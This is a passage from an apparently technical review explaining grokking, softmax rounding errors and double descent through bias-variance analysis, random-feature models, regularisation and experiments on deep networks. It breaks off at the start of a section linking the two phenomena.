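| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Average gradient subtracted, 32-bit | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
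| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

Most of these differences are uncertain, because each setting had only three to five runs and standard deviations were as high as about five points. The exception is that Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the average gradient does badly at small ε. It makes the gradients sum to zero again, but with 31 possible answers, the right answer gets only 1/31 of the gradient it should have. This separates two effects of the collapse. The spikes occur because the gradients no longer sum to zero, while the missing gradient for the right answer hinders learning.

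Ordinary software testing could have found the error. Maaz wrote a short test that checks whether softmax gradients sum to zero, as they must, and PyTorch failed it on random inputs. The test also exposed a mistake in the first code that Barron and colleagues published, which produced invalid gradients for some extreme inputs. They traced the mistake to an AI agent that had simplified the code for the paper. Their experiments had used a different version.

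In an independent test, *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) studied transformers that lost their accuracy after grokking addition modulo 113. With the standard loss, all five networks collapsed, falling below 90% accuracy on both training and test data. None of the copies switched to an accurate loss at step 6,000 had collapsed by step 100,000. Correcting the gradient only at the update that caused the collapse did not prevent collapse in any of the five, so the damage must build up over earlier steps. Four networks with an extra normalisation step collapsed even with the accurate loss, so rounding does not explain every late failure.

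### Do the spikes help?

Slingshots might help a network generalise even if they come from a software error. In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike and eventually reached 100%. They suggest that the spikes move the network out of one solution and let it reach a better one.

Barron and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for networks without weight decay that normalise their activations just before the output layer. Larger weights before the normalisation leave the logits unchanged but make each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges these weights, so it acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. Where weight decay already controlled the weight norm, they found that spikes only slowed grokking and made it less reliable.

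Neither explanation implies that the spikes are essential to grokking. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked with weight decay and without slingshots. Slingshots can also occur without grokking. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, always keeping a + b and b + a together in either the training set or the test set. Slingshots still occurred, but test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

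Slingshots are also rare in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues point out that weight decay limits the margins, and that training on small random batches makes it unlikely that every example collapses at once. When they trained a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. But calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic made the logits grow faster, so rounding did not drive their growth.

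### What remains in exact arithmetic

The circuits and the competition between them do not depend on the rounding error. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues used 64-bit precision to avoid it. The trigonometric circuit and ungrokking therefore result from learning, at least in networks with weight decay. Networks trained with the corrected loss still grok, but faster and more reliably.

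Rounding errors cause only part of the effect of large logits. Even without rounding, the gradient on a memorised example shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each extra unit of margin. Truong traced most of the norm's effect on the grokking delay to the scale of the logits, at norms where softmax collapse did not occur. Changing that scale hardly affected the time to memorise. With squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, a norm 15% above its usual value made grokking take only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times with softmax. Rescaling could not explain the effect with squared error.

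Rounding errors caused the slingshots and the complete halt in learning at a particular margin, but they explain only part of the need for weight decay. They account for why some networks that had begun to generalise suddenly stopped. However, Prieto and colleagues also found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise without regularisation when they used squared error, which doesn't involve softmax, where these rounding errors arise.

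Exact arithmetic might not be enough to produce grokking, even with the usual loss. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent without weight decay would need about 10^100 steps to grok. Long before that, the updates would become too small to change the stored weights. Prieto and colleagues observed this second rounding error when they trained with plain gradient descent.

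## Why does test error peak and then fall again?

Grokking happens within one long training run, whereas double descent is a pattern across many models of different sizes. Double descent doesn't require long training or a deep network. It appears even in linear regression, where a short formula describes the peak.

### The textbook curve

Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many training samples from one source, then asking every fitted model about the same new input. The expected squared error has three parts:

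error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions + σ²

The first part is the squared bias, which is the squared error of the models' average prediction. The second part, the variance, measures how much the prediction depends on the training sample. The last part, σ², is noise in the answers, which no model can remove. If the true value is 10 and three fitted models predict 7, 8 and 9, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 2/3.

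Extra parameters lower the bias but raise the variance, and their sum follows the classic U-shaped curve. Belkin and colleagues cite *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, for the warning that a model with zero training error will typically do badly on new data. Yet practitioners routinely trained networks to nearly zero training error, and those networks did well on new data.

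Belkin and colleagues also found double descent when they trained both layers of a small network on 4,000 images of digits, instead of keeping the first layer fixed. The test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of training examples multiplied by the ten possible answers. They also found it in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

The peak and later fall in test error are consistent with the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity. The variance can rise steeply near the interpolation threshold and then fall again, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

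### An older peak

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, disputed Belkin and colleagues' suggestion that earlier researchers had overlooked double descent. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found both descents in experiments on artificial data, plotting error against the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. Physicists who studied learning often plotted error against the ratio of the two. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that error peaks where this ratio is one and falls on either side. In 2000, Duin published curves for real data that look much like those of 2018.

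According to *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020), the 1992 paper that popularised the bias-variance trade-off for neural networks reported part of this pattern. Variance eventually fell as a network became wider, which the 1992 paper attributed to a quirk of the optimisation.

Common practice also hid the peak. Belkin and colleagues point out that classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, and that those who used richer models almost always added a penalty that smoothed the fit. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) add in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that much of the classical theory measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the answers. All models that fit the training data exactly make the same predictions at those inputs, so adding parameters beyond that point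 can't reduce this error.

The effect already had a name, "peaking", which appears in the subtitle of *Reply to Loog et al.* (2020), "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". Unlike "peaking", which describes a bad region to avoid, "double descent" draws attention to the second fall in test error beyond that region. Loog and colleagues accept that the 2018 results went significantly further than the earlier ones by including neural networks and random forests. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the phenomenon with prompting a critical re-evaluation of some core principles of deep learning.

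A well-known name also helps people recognise the same pattern elsewhere. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, studied how to reconstruct a map of sea surface temperatures from a few sensors. Error spiked when the number of sensors was close to the number of patterns in the model, a common choice in their field. The spike had already appeared in the documentation of a popular software package, but nobody had discussed it as a distinct phenomenon. The name did not explain the peak, though. Its cause is easiest to see in the model where physicists first found it.

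### How a fit magnifies noise

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features. Suppose that n training examples follow

y = Xβ + noise

where X is the data matrix, with one row per example and one column per feature, β is the list of true coefficients, and the noise has variance σ². The fitted coefficients b are those that minimise the squared training error ‖y − Xb‖². When n is much larger than p, no choice of b can follow every fluctuation in the answers, and much of the noise averages out. When n = p, there is normally exactly one exact fit, and it has to reproduce the noise too.

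Suppose two examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both true coefficients are 1. The correct answers are 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second answer to 2.2, the only coefficients that fit both examples exactly are b = (0, 2). An error of 0.1 in one answer has moved each coefficient by 1. For a new input (1, −1), where the correct answer is 0, the model predicts −2.

The two examples are nearly the same, so the data give little information about the difference between the coefficients. The singular values of X measure this. They are the factors by which X stretches or shrinks different directions in the space of coefficients, and here they are about 2.05 and 0.049. Recovering the coefficients means dividing by these values, so noise along the direction with the smaller one grows about twentyfold.

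If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, noise in the training answers adds

σ² Σᵢ 1/sᵢ²

to the expected squared error on new inputs, where the sum covers all nonzero singular values sᵢ. A single tiny singular value can dominate the sum.

When p is close to n, a large random data matrix has very small singular values. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, puts the smallest nonzero one near |√n − √p|. With n = 1,000 examples, it is about 9.3 for p = 500 features, 1.6 for 900, 1.5 for 1,100 and 13.1 for 2,000. The data matrix is therefore worst conditioned at the interpolation threshold and better conditioned on both sides.

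### Choosing among exact fits

Past the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Suppose we add a third feature to the two examples above, with the values 0 and 1 and a true coefficient of 0. The old solution, written as (0, 2, 0), still fits and predicts −2 for the input (1, −1, 0). But the exact fit with the smallest norm is about (0.995, 1.005, 0.100), which predicts −0.01. The two examples differ clearly on the new feature, so a small coefficient on it can fit the noise.

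Gradient descent finds this minimum-norm solution without any instruction to do so, provided that it starts from zero and the learning rate is small enough. For squared error, with constant factors absorbed into the learning rate, each step is

b ← b + η Xᵀ(y − Xb)

This adds a multiple of each training input to b, so b remains a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other exact fit equals the final b plus a vector at right angles to all of those inputs, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is longer. In Musat's example of learning to add from 1 + 1 = 2, the weights started at (−1, 1) and needed weight decay to reach (1, 1). Gradient descent alone would have taken them straight there from (0, 0).

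The n training inputs span only n of the p directions in the space of coefficients, and the minimum-norm solution b has no component outside that span. It therefore misses the part of β that lies outside. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that part accounts on average for a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of β.

### The risk formula

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, combined the two effects for uncorrelated features of variance 1. (Trevor Hastie is also an author of the textbook that Belkin and colleagues cited.) Let γ = p/n be the number of parameters per example. As n and p grow in this ratio, the risk, which is the expected squared error on new inputs without the noise in the new answers, approaches

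σ² γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

|β|² (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

Below the threshold, the model has no bias, and all the risk is variance. Above it, the first term is the bias from the missing directions and the second is the variance. With σ² = 1 and |β|² = 5:

| γ | Bias term | Variance term | Risk | Squared norm of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
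| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Variance causes both the peak and the second descent. Between γ = 1.1 and γ = 2, it drops by 9, while the bias rises by only about 2. The risk reaches its second low of about 3.47 at γ = 1.81. Beyond that, little variance is left to remove, so the bias rises faster than the variance falls, and the risk climbs towards 5, the risk of a model that always predicts zero. At large γ, the fitted coefficients capture almost none of β, so the model predicts close to zero. Between γ = 0.83 and γ = 1.25, the model does worse than if it always predicted zero.

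The last column, from a companion formula by Hastie and colleagues, helps explain why the norm of the coefficients and the test error peaked together in the 2018 experiment. In linear regression, small singular values make both large. Below the threshold, the squared norm equals the risk plus |β|². Above it, both formulas include the variance term σ²/(γ − 1), but as γ grows, the signal term falls in the norm and rises in the risk. From γ = 2 to γ = 10, the norm falls while the predictions get worse. A smaller norm alone therefore doesn't explain better predictions, and Belkin and colleagues' proposed mechanism also depends on small-norm functions suiting the task.

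### When larger models win

In this model, risk is lowest when there are very few parameters per example (0.11 at γ = 0.1), and the curve has no first descent. This is because the model always includes every feature that matters, so even the smallest model has no bias.

Leaving features out of the model brings back the textbook U-shaped risk curve. Because the features are uncorrelated, the signal the model misses acts like extra noise. In an invented example, this missing signal starts at 5 and halves each time γ rises by 0.1. The risk falls from 5 with no features to about 1.2 at γ = 0.4, rises to 9.1 at γ = 0.9 and drops to 3.5 at γ = 2. The curve shows a full double descent, but its second low is well above its first.

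In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) demonstrate the curve by fitting polynomials to 20 noisy points. Degree 5 was the classical optimum, the error peaked near degree 20, and degree 50 did better than the peak. They conclude that adding parameters gives a good model "for free", without a search for the best small one. But the improvement they describe is over the worst model, which doesn't show that degree 50 beats degree 5.

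Larger models have lower test error when the extra features carry information about the same underlying causes. Hastie and colleagues analysed a case in which a few hidden variables determine the answer and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature then works like another thermometer in the same room. For natural settings, the risk keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinite model size. They found that the lowest risk can also lie past the threshold when a model leaves out enough of the signal, but the risk then eventually rises again as the model grows.

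The scale of the features can also affect test error. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted several curves with polynomials whose higher-degree terms were scaled down. A small feature needs a large coefficient to change the fit much, so the minimum-norm solution fits as much of the curve as possible with low-degree terms, and the high-degree terms mainly absorb noise. Below the threshold, changing the scale made no difference because there is only one best fit. Above it, the scale affected the error, though much less than the number of parameters did below the threshold.

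### Counting parameters differently

Curth and colleagues accept the curves but dispute that they depart from the textbook U shape. Their clearest example is the random forest. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves, or final branches, to a single decision tree. Once the tree fitted the data and more leaves were no longer useful, they added parameters by averaging more trees. The second descent starts exactly at this switch. When Curth and colleagues switched earlier, the peak moved or disappeared.

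A similar change happens in linear regression, but it is harder to see. Curth and colleagues proved that a minimum-norm fit with p > n features is equivalent to an ordinary fit with n coefficients. The fit first condenses the p features into n combinations, without using the answers, and then fits one coefficient to each. Features beyond the nth improve the combinations but do not add fitted coefficients. When they plotted error against a measure of the effective number of parameters used on new inputs, the curves for trees, boosting (another way of combining trees) and linear regression took more traditional shapes.

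This is a fair objection to the claim that classical statistics failed. It is compatible with the variance calculation, which also depends on the data determining only n directions. Someone who enlarges a model in the usual way will still see the peak. Curth and colleagues studied only methods other than deep learning, so their result does not show that the same relabelling works for deep networks.

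### From regression to simple networks

In linear regression, adding a parameter means adding an input feature, which changes the task as well as the model. Random-feature models separate the two. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, describe them as two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(θᵢ · x/√D)

Here x has D numbers, each θᵢ is a random list of weights, and training changes only the P output weights aᵢ. The hidden neurons act as features, so fitting the output weights is linear regression again. P can now increase without changing the task. With almost no penalty on the weights, test error peaks when P equals the number of training examples.

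The same mathematics covers wide networks in lazy training, where the network's gradients at initialization serve as fixed random features. Hastie and colleagues caution that the correspondence holds only in this regime. Their formulas do not cover networks that learn their features, because feature learning changes the data matrix during training.

Random-feature models also explain why test error can peak without noisy answers. In linear regression, the peak disappears from the risk formula when σ² is zero. A random-feature model, however, usually can't represent the true function exactly with a finite number of features. At the threshold it still has to fit the part it can't represent, which d'Ascoli and colleagues describe as a second kind of noise. With more features, both kinds of noise spread over many coefficients and largely average out.

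### Splitting the variance

Even in linear regression, how the error splits into bias and variance depends on what one averages over. Hastie and colleagues fix the training inputs and average only over the noise, which gives a bias term of 2.5 at γ = 2. If one also averages over the training inputs, the average fit is β/2 and its error is 5 × (1/2)² = 1.25. The other 1.25 becomes variance from the choice of inputs.

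Random-feature models add a third source of chance, the starting weights, and this led researchers to conflicting diagnoses. Some earlier analyses counted the effect of the starting weights as bias and concluded that the bias itself becomes infinite at the threshold. D'Ascoli and colleagues separated the risk into four parts:

risk = noise variance + initialisation variance + sampling variance + squared bias

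In their calculation, with almost no penalty on the weights, the noise and initialisation parts of the test error become infinite at the threshold and then fall. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite at the threshold and are constant beyond it, so the second descent comes entirely from the noise and initialisation parts. They used a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations with only 200 input dimensions closely matched its results.

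Adlam and Pennington showed that the split of variance between the training sample and the starting weights depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the error in a prediction is s × i, where the training sample sets s to +1 or −1 and the starting weights independently set i to +1 or −1. The variance is 1. Averaging over starting weights first gives a mean error of zero for every sample, which attributes all the variance to the starting weights. Averaging over samples first attributes it all to the sample, even though neither source has any effect without the other.

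They therefore gave the interaction its own term:

V = V(weights) + V(data) + V(weights and data together)

Calculations for random-feature models show that only the variance from the interaction between the weights and the training data becomes infinite at the threshold. When the training data is split into the inputs and the noise in the answers, two terms become infinite: the interaction of weights and inputs, and the interaction of all three sources. The first remains even when the answers contain no noise, so noise makes the peak worse but does not cause it. The bias never rises as the network gets wider.

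The results of d'Ascoli and colleagues are a special case of this scheme. Their initialisation variance includes the interaction of weights and inputs, and their noise variance includes the three-way interaction. The two decompositions therefore give the same peak size but divide it differently among the sources of variance. Adlam and Pennington's division is less arbitrary, but it applies to models with random starting weights. Ordinary linear regression has no such weights, and its peak comes from the interaction of the training inputs with the noise. For random-feature models, Adlam and Pennington's account implies that averaging over either the starting weights or the training samples alone should remove the peak.

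## What can the bias-variance account of double descent predict?

If variance causes the peak in test error, adding variance near the interpolation threshold should raise the peak, and removing variance should lower it. In linear regression, the risk formula gives the size of each effect. Past the threshold, the variance term is σ²/(γ − 1), so doubling the noise variance doubles the term. Averaging five fits to the same inputs, each with independent noise in the answers, divides the term by five. With σ² = 1 and |β|² = 5 as before, averaging cuts the risk from 10.45 to 2.45 at γ = 1.1, but only from 4.25 to 4.05 at γ = 5. Deep networks have no such formula, so experiments on them mostly test the direction of an effect rather than its size.

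### Noise and averaging in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for these effects in three kinds of network. Two were image classifiers: a five-layer convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, and ResNet18, a deeper CNN with shortcuts between layers. The third was a six-layer transformer for translation. They varied each network's width but not its depth. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. To add label noise, they gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images before training began. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs, normally without weight decay.

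| Network and data | Added label noise | Test error as the network widens |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | None | Plateau near the threshold |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5% to 20% | Peak, higher with more noise |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | None, 10%, 20% | Peak at every noise level |
| Five-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 10%, 20% | Peak |
| Five-layer CNN, CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Transformer, two translation datasets | None | Peak (in test loss) |

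The peaks without added label noise are consistent with the variance account, because random-feature models can have them too. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise believe that label noise matters mainly because it makes the data harder for the network to represent.

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that in CNNs and ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, raising label noise from 0 to 10% and 20% made the peak higher and shifted it toward larger networks. The linear formula predicts the higher peak but not the shift, because its threshold is p = n regardless of noise. In a deep network, wrong labels are harder to fit, so the threshold moves. Data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, also shifted the peak toward larger networks.

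To test averaging, Nakkiran and colleagues had five networks vote on each image. Voting helped most near the threshold, both for ResNets trained with 15% label noise and for CNNs trained with none. Each ResNet had its own random draw of wrong labels, much like the five linear fits above. The CNNs apparently differed only in the randomness of training, so they come closer to testing Adlam and Pennington's prediction that averaging over starting weights alone should remove the peak. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), Wilson and Izmailov found that averaging deep networks can eliminate the peak.

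### Longer training and more data

A network needs time to fit its training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues defined a threshold that takes the training procedure into account. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a procedure is the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, set to 0.1 by rule of thumb. The paper hypothesizes that any change that raises the EMC should lower test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two are close, the same change may raise or lower test error.

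Longer training raises the EMC, so a single large network should pass through the threshold as it trains. In large ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, test error did fall, rise and fall again. It fell and then rose in medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, and only fell in small ones. Nakkiran and colleagues believed that nobody had proposed this version of double descent before. Stopping as soon as test error rises can therefore be a mistake, because the final error is sometimes lower than the first minimum.

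*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) adds that the effect needs a minimum amount of label noise. ResNet18s of standard width or wider showed it strongly once more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong, while narrower ones showed little of it at any noise level tested. A linear model in the same paper predicts that networks above a certain size should not show the effect, but the paper does not make clear how wide a ResNet18 would have to be to avoid it.

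The account predicts that more data can make a model worse. In linear regression with 1,000 features and the same σ² and |β|² as before, the risk is 3.5 with 500 examples, about 10.4 with 909 and 1 with 2,000. The first increase in data moves the model closer to the threshold, at 1,000 examples, and the second moves it past.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same reversal in transformers that translated German into English. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. More data lowered the curve of test loss against model size overall, but also moved its peak to larger models, so the two curves crossed. In CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, where four times as much data brought no improvement. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports cases where extra data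 harmed autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs without labels.

### Tuning the penalty

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients and minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖². Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, calculated its risk for d uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1. On average, a direction with singular value s contributes

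(σ²s² + λ²|β|²/d) / (s² + λ)²

Without a penalty this is σ²/s², which becomes enormous when s is tiny. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/|β|², and it reduces the contribution to

σ² / (s² + dσ²/|β|²)

which cannot exceed |β|²/d, however small s is. In their example d = 500, σ = 0.5 and |β| = 1, so the best λ is 125. A direction with s = 0.1 would add 25 to the risk without a penalty but only 0.002 with it.

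The formula gives a short proof that more data never hurts in this setting. An additional example cannot lower any singular value, and every contribution shrinks as s grows. Larger models are also provably never worse under the best penalty, when each model sees a random projection of the inputs. Both results hold at any finite size and for any true coefficients.

These results do not hold for every kind of data. In a counterexample with two features, 98% of examples involve only the first feature and have the answer 1. The other 2% involve only the second, and their answer is randomly +20 or −20. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two, because the same λ must be used for both the clean feature and the noisy one.

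For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer CNNs of many widths on CIFAR-100 for a million steps. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked as width increased, but with the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily. The best value varied with width, which may be why CNNs in the 2019 experiments still showed double descent with a fixed weight decay. Stopping training at the best moment also usually removed the peak, but not for ResNets on CIFAR-100. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that such standard practices may explain why language models seldom show a peak.

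These results are consistent with the variance account, but the EMC hypothesis would explain the missing peak without reference to variance. Strong weight decay also stops a network from fitting its training data, which lowers its EMC.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth and colleagues needed a common scale for the two ways of adding parameters that they had found in the classic plots. They used the fact that trees, boosting and linear regression all predict with a weighted sum of the training answers:

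f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ

If the weights sᵢ(x) do not depend on the answers, noise of variance σ² gives the prediction a variance of σ² Σᵢ sᵢ(x)². Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as

p(eff) = n × average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over a set of inputs x

A method that averages the k nearest of n training examples gives each of them a weight of 1/k, so its number of effective parameters, p(eff), is n/k. In linear regression past the interpolation threshold, p(eff) stays at n on the training inputs, where the model fits every label exactly, but falls on new inputs as the model gains parameters.

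The p(eff) measured on new inputs is therefore the variance multiplied by n/σ². In the linear model with 1,000 examples, p(eff) is 10,000 at γ = 1.1, where the risk is 10.45; 1,000 at γ = 2, where the risk is 3.5; and 250 at γ = 5, where the risk is 4.25. These three points form a U when risk is plotted against p(eff). But p(eff) does not determine the error by itself, because the model at γ = 0.5 has the same p(eff) as the one at γ = 2 and a risk of only 1. Restoring the U shape this way largely restates the variance account.

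In linear regression with n training examples, Curth and colleagues fitted coefficients to fewer than n combinations of features, then added features that only improved those combinations. This moved the peak or removed it. By alternating between adding combinations and adding features to improve them, they produced several peaks, some well beyond the point where the number of features, p, equals n. A second descent could occur even in models that never fit their training data exactly, so reaching the interpolation threshold does not cause the descent. The variance account can accommodate this because it depends on small singular values, and Curth and colleagues show that the extra features make the data matrix better conditioned.

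In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) repeated the tree experiments on a medical task, predicting from 500 genomes whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug isoniazid. As a single tree grew to 500 leaves, its error fell to about 0.115 and then rose to 0.145. Averaging up to 50 trees brought the error down to about 0.10. There was no second descent when only the number of leaves or only the number of trees changed. Curth and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the figures are unreliable. The paper used one random seed, and in another of its experiments a single tree with up to 500 leaves had an error of 0.194 instead of 0.145, a difference larger than the rise from 0.115 to 0.145.

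The critique does not cover deep networks, and widening a deep network involves no obvious switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. This extends the pattern to small networks, though not to deep ones.

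*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) studied ResNet18s using effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions in parameter space the training data determine. It rose and fell with test loss as the networks widened, and calculating it required no test data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports the same pattern in a ResNet18 and a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression this kind of measure does not decrease once parameters outnumber training examples, so it cannot explain the second descent there. The disagreement may arise because the two linear models scale their features differently. Both measures describe a network that has already been trained.

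### Predicting a whole curve

The most precise predictions are for the error in reconstructed maps of sea temperature, which have 44,219 points and use up to 200 sensors and 100 patterns learned from past data. Klishin and colleagues derived a formula that calculates the average error from the past data, the sensor positions and the noise level, without any fitted parameters. They compared it with measured errors under 16 combinations of sensor placement, noise, data and method, and it matched the location and height of every spike in error. Computing the formula took about 3 seconds, compared with 50 minutes to measure the errors directly.

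The formula also shows that error can spike away from the threshold. With carefully placed sensors, the error spiked near 100 sensors, to about ten times the normal variation in temperature. With randomly placed sensors, it first spiked at 24, because the twenty-fourth sensor was at a spot where the 100 patterns hardly vary. Its reading carried almost no usable signal, and the reconstruction greatly magnified the noise in it. Regularisation removed the spikes in every case. Because the method is linear, its average error follows from algebra, and the forecast could fail mainly if new temperatures varied differently from past ones. Even so, the formula predicts the error in advance for particular sensors, not just for an average random matrix.

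### When bias keeps rising

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are a harder test. The network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image, so its training is a form of regression. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) paired each of n training images with m fixed samples of noise. They calculated the error of a random-feature model and also trained U-Nets, a type of CNN, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces.

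An exact fit to n images of d pixels, with m noise samples per image, has to satisfy n × m × d conditions. The random-feature model peaked when it had that many trainable parameters, and the U-Nets peaked at roughly the same count. For 2,048 images of 32 × 32 pixels and 8 noise samples each, this is about 16.8 million parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold for U-Nets in general, partly because a U-Net reuses the same weights across the image.

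Past the peak in test loss, variance fell as expected. But in the random-feature model, bias started to rise long before that peak and kept rising until it levelled off. In the U-Nets, bias rose to a peak and then levelled off. In both, test loss eventually settled above its first minimum, so the largest models did worse than much smaller ones.

The cause is the training objective. If the training images were the only images, the best way to remove noise would be to pull every noisy image towards the training images it resembles. A large network learns to do this. The rule it learns depends on which images were in the training set, which adds variance. Even averaged over training sets, the rule is wrong for new faces, which adds bias. Bias also rises past the threshold in the linear model of Hastie and colleagues, but there it rises because the data cover a shrinking share of the directions.

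With one noise sample per image, the random-feature model showed ordinary double descent, and its error reached a lower minimum after the peak than before it. Real diffusion models are trained on around 2,000 noise samples per image, which moves the peak to very large model sizes, so the models in use are still in the range where error rises towards the peak. Regularisation helped here too. With the best penalty at each size, the random-feature model's error fell steadily as the model grew. Early stopping removed the peak from the U-Nets' test loss, but not from a separate measure of image quality.

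The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so it would have held whether the bias rose or fell. Urfin and colleagues could predict the rise only by solving a specific model.

### Locating the peak in advance

For linear and random-feature models, researchers can calculate the location and height of the peak before fitting anything if they know the noise and the structure of the data. For some simple networks, such as Belkin and colleagues' two-layer network, counting parameters and examples gives the approximate location. But counting can fail even in small systems. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), a physical learning network peaked at 6.4 parameters per training example. The paper's explanation, offered after the measurement, is that the network is small and its parameters are restricted (for example, they cannot be negative).

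In deep networks, no rule based only on the numbers of parameters and examples can predict where the peak falls, because label noise, data augmentation and training time all move it without changing either number. The peak's height is even harder to predict. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls a complete theory of nonlinear deep networks elusive, and the error bound in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* does not give a tight formula for them. The account does predict the direction of change under an intervention in deep networks, and those predictions have mostly held.

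OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes the peak as occurring "predictably" where models can barely fit the training set. This regularity is useful and could have turned out false. But it is a weak forecast, since Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε and do not fully understand what sets the width of the critical region. Within that region, their hypothesis allows test error to go either up or down. Finding the region usually requires training networks of several sizes to see which fit the data, and anyone who has done that can measure the networks' test error directly.

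## Are grokking and double descent the same thing?

A single training run can show grokking in its accuracy and double descent in its loss. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated Power and colleagues' experiment on modular division. Test accuracy stayed on a long plateau and then jumped, as in grokking, while test loss fell, rose and fell again, as in double descent over training time. Power and colleagues had regarded the two as distinct because grokking comes so long after the network has fitted its training data. Davies and colleagues argue that both come from the same learning process.

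### Fast and slow patterns

Davies and colleagues describe a network as a set of patterns, or ways of getting examples right, that develop at different speeds. The probability that pattern i classifies a training example correctly at time t is

pᵢ(t) = cᵢ / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

where cᵢ is the largest share of examples the pattern can ever get right, aᵢ is its learning speed and bᵢ is the time at which it is halfway there. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalises.

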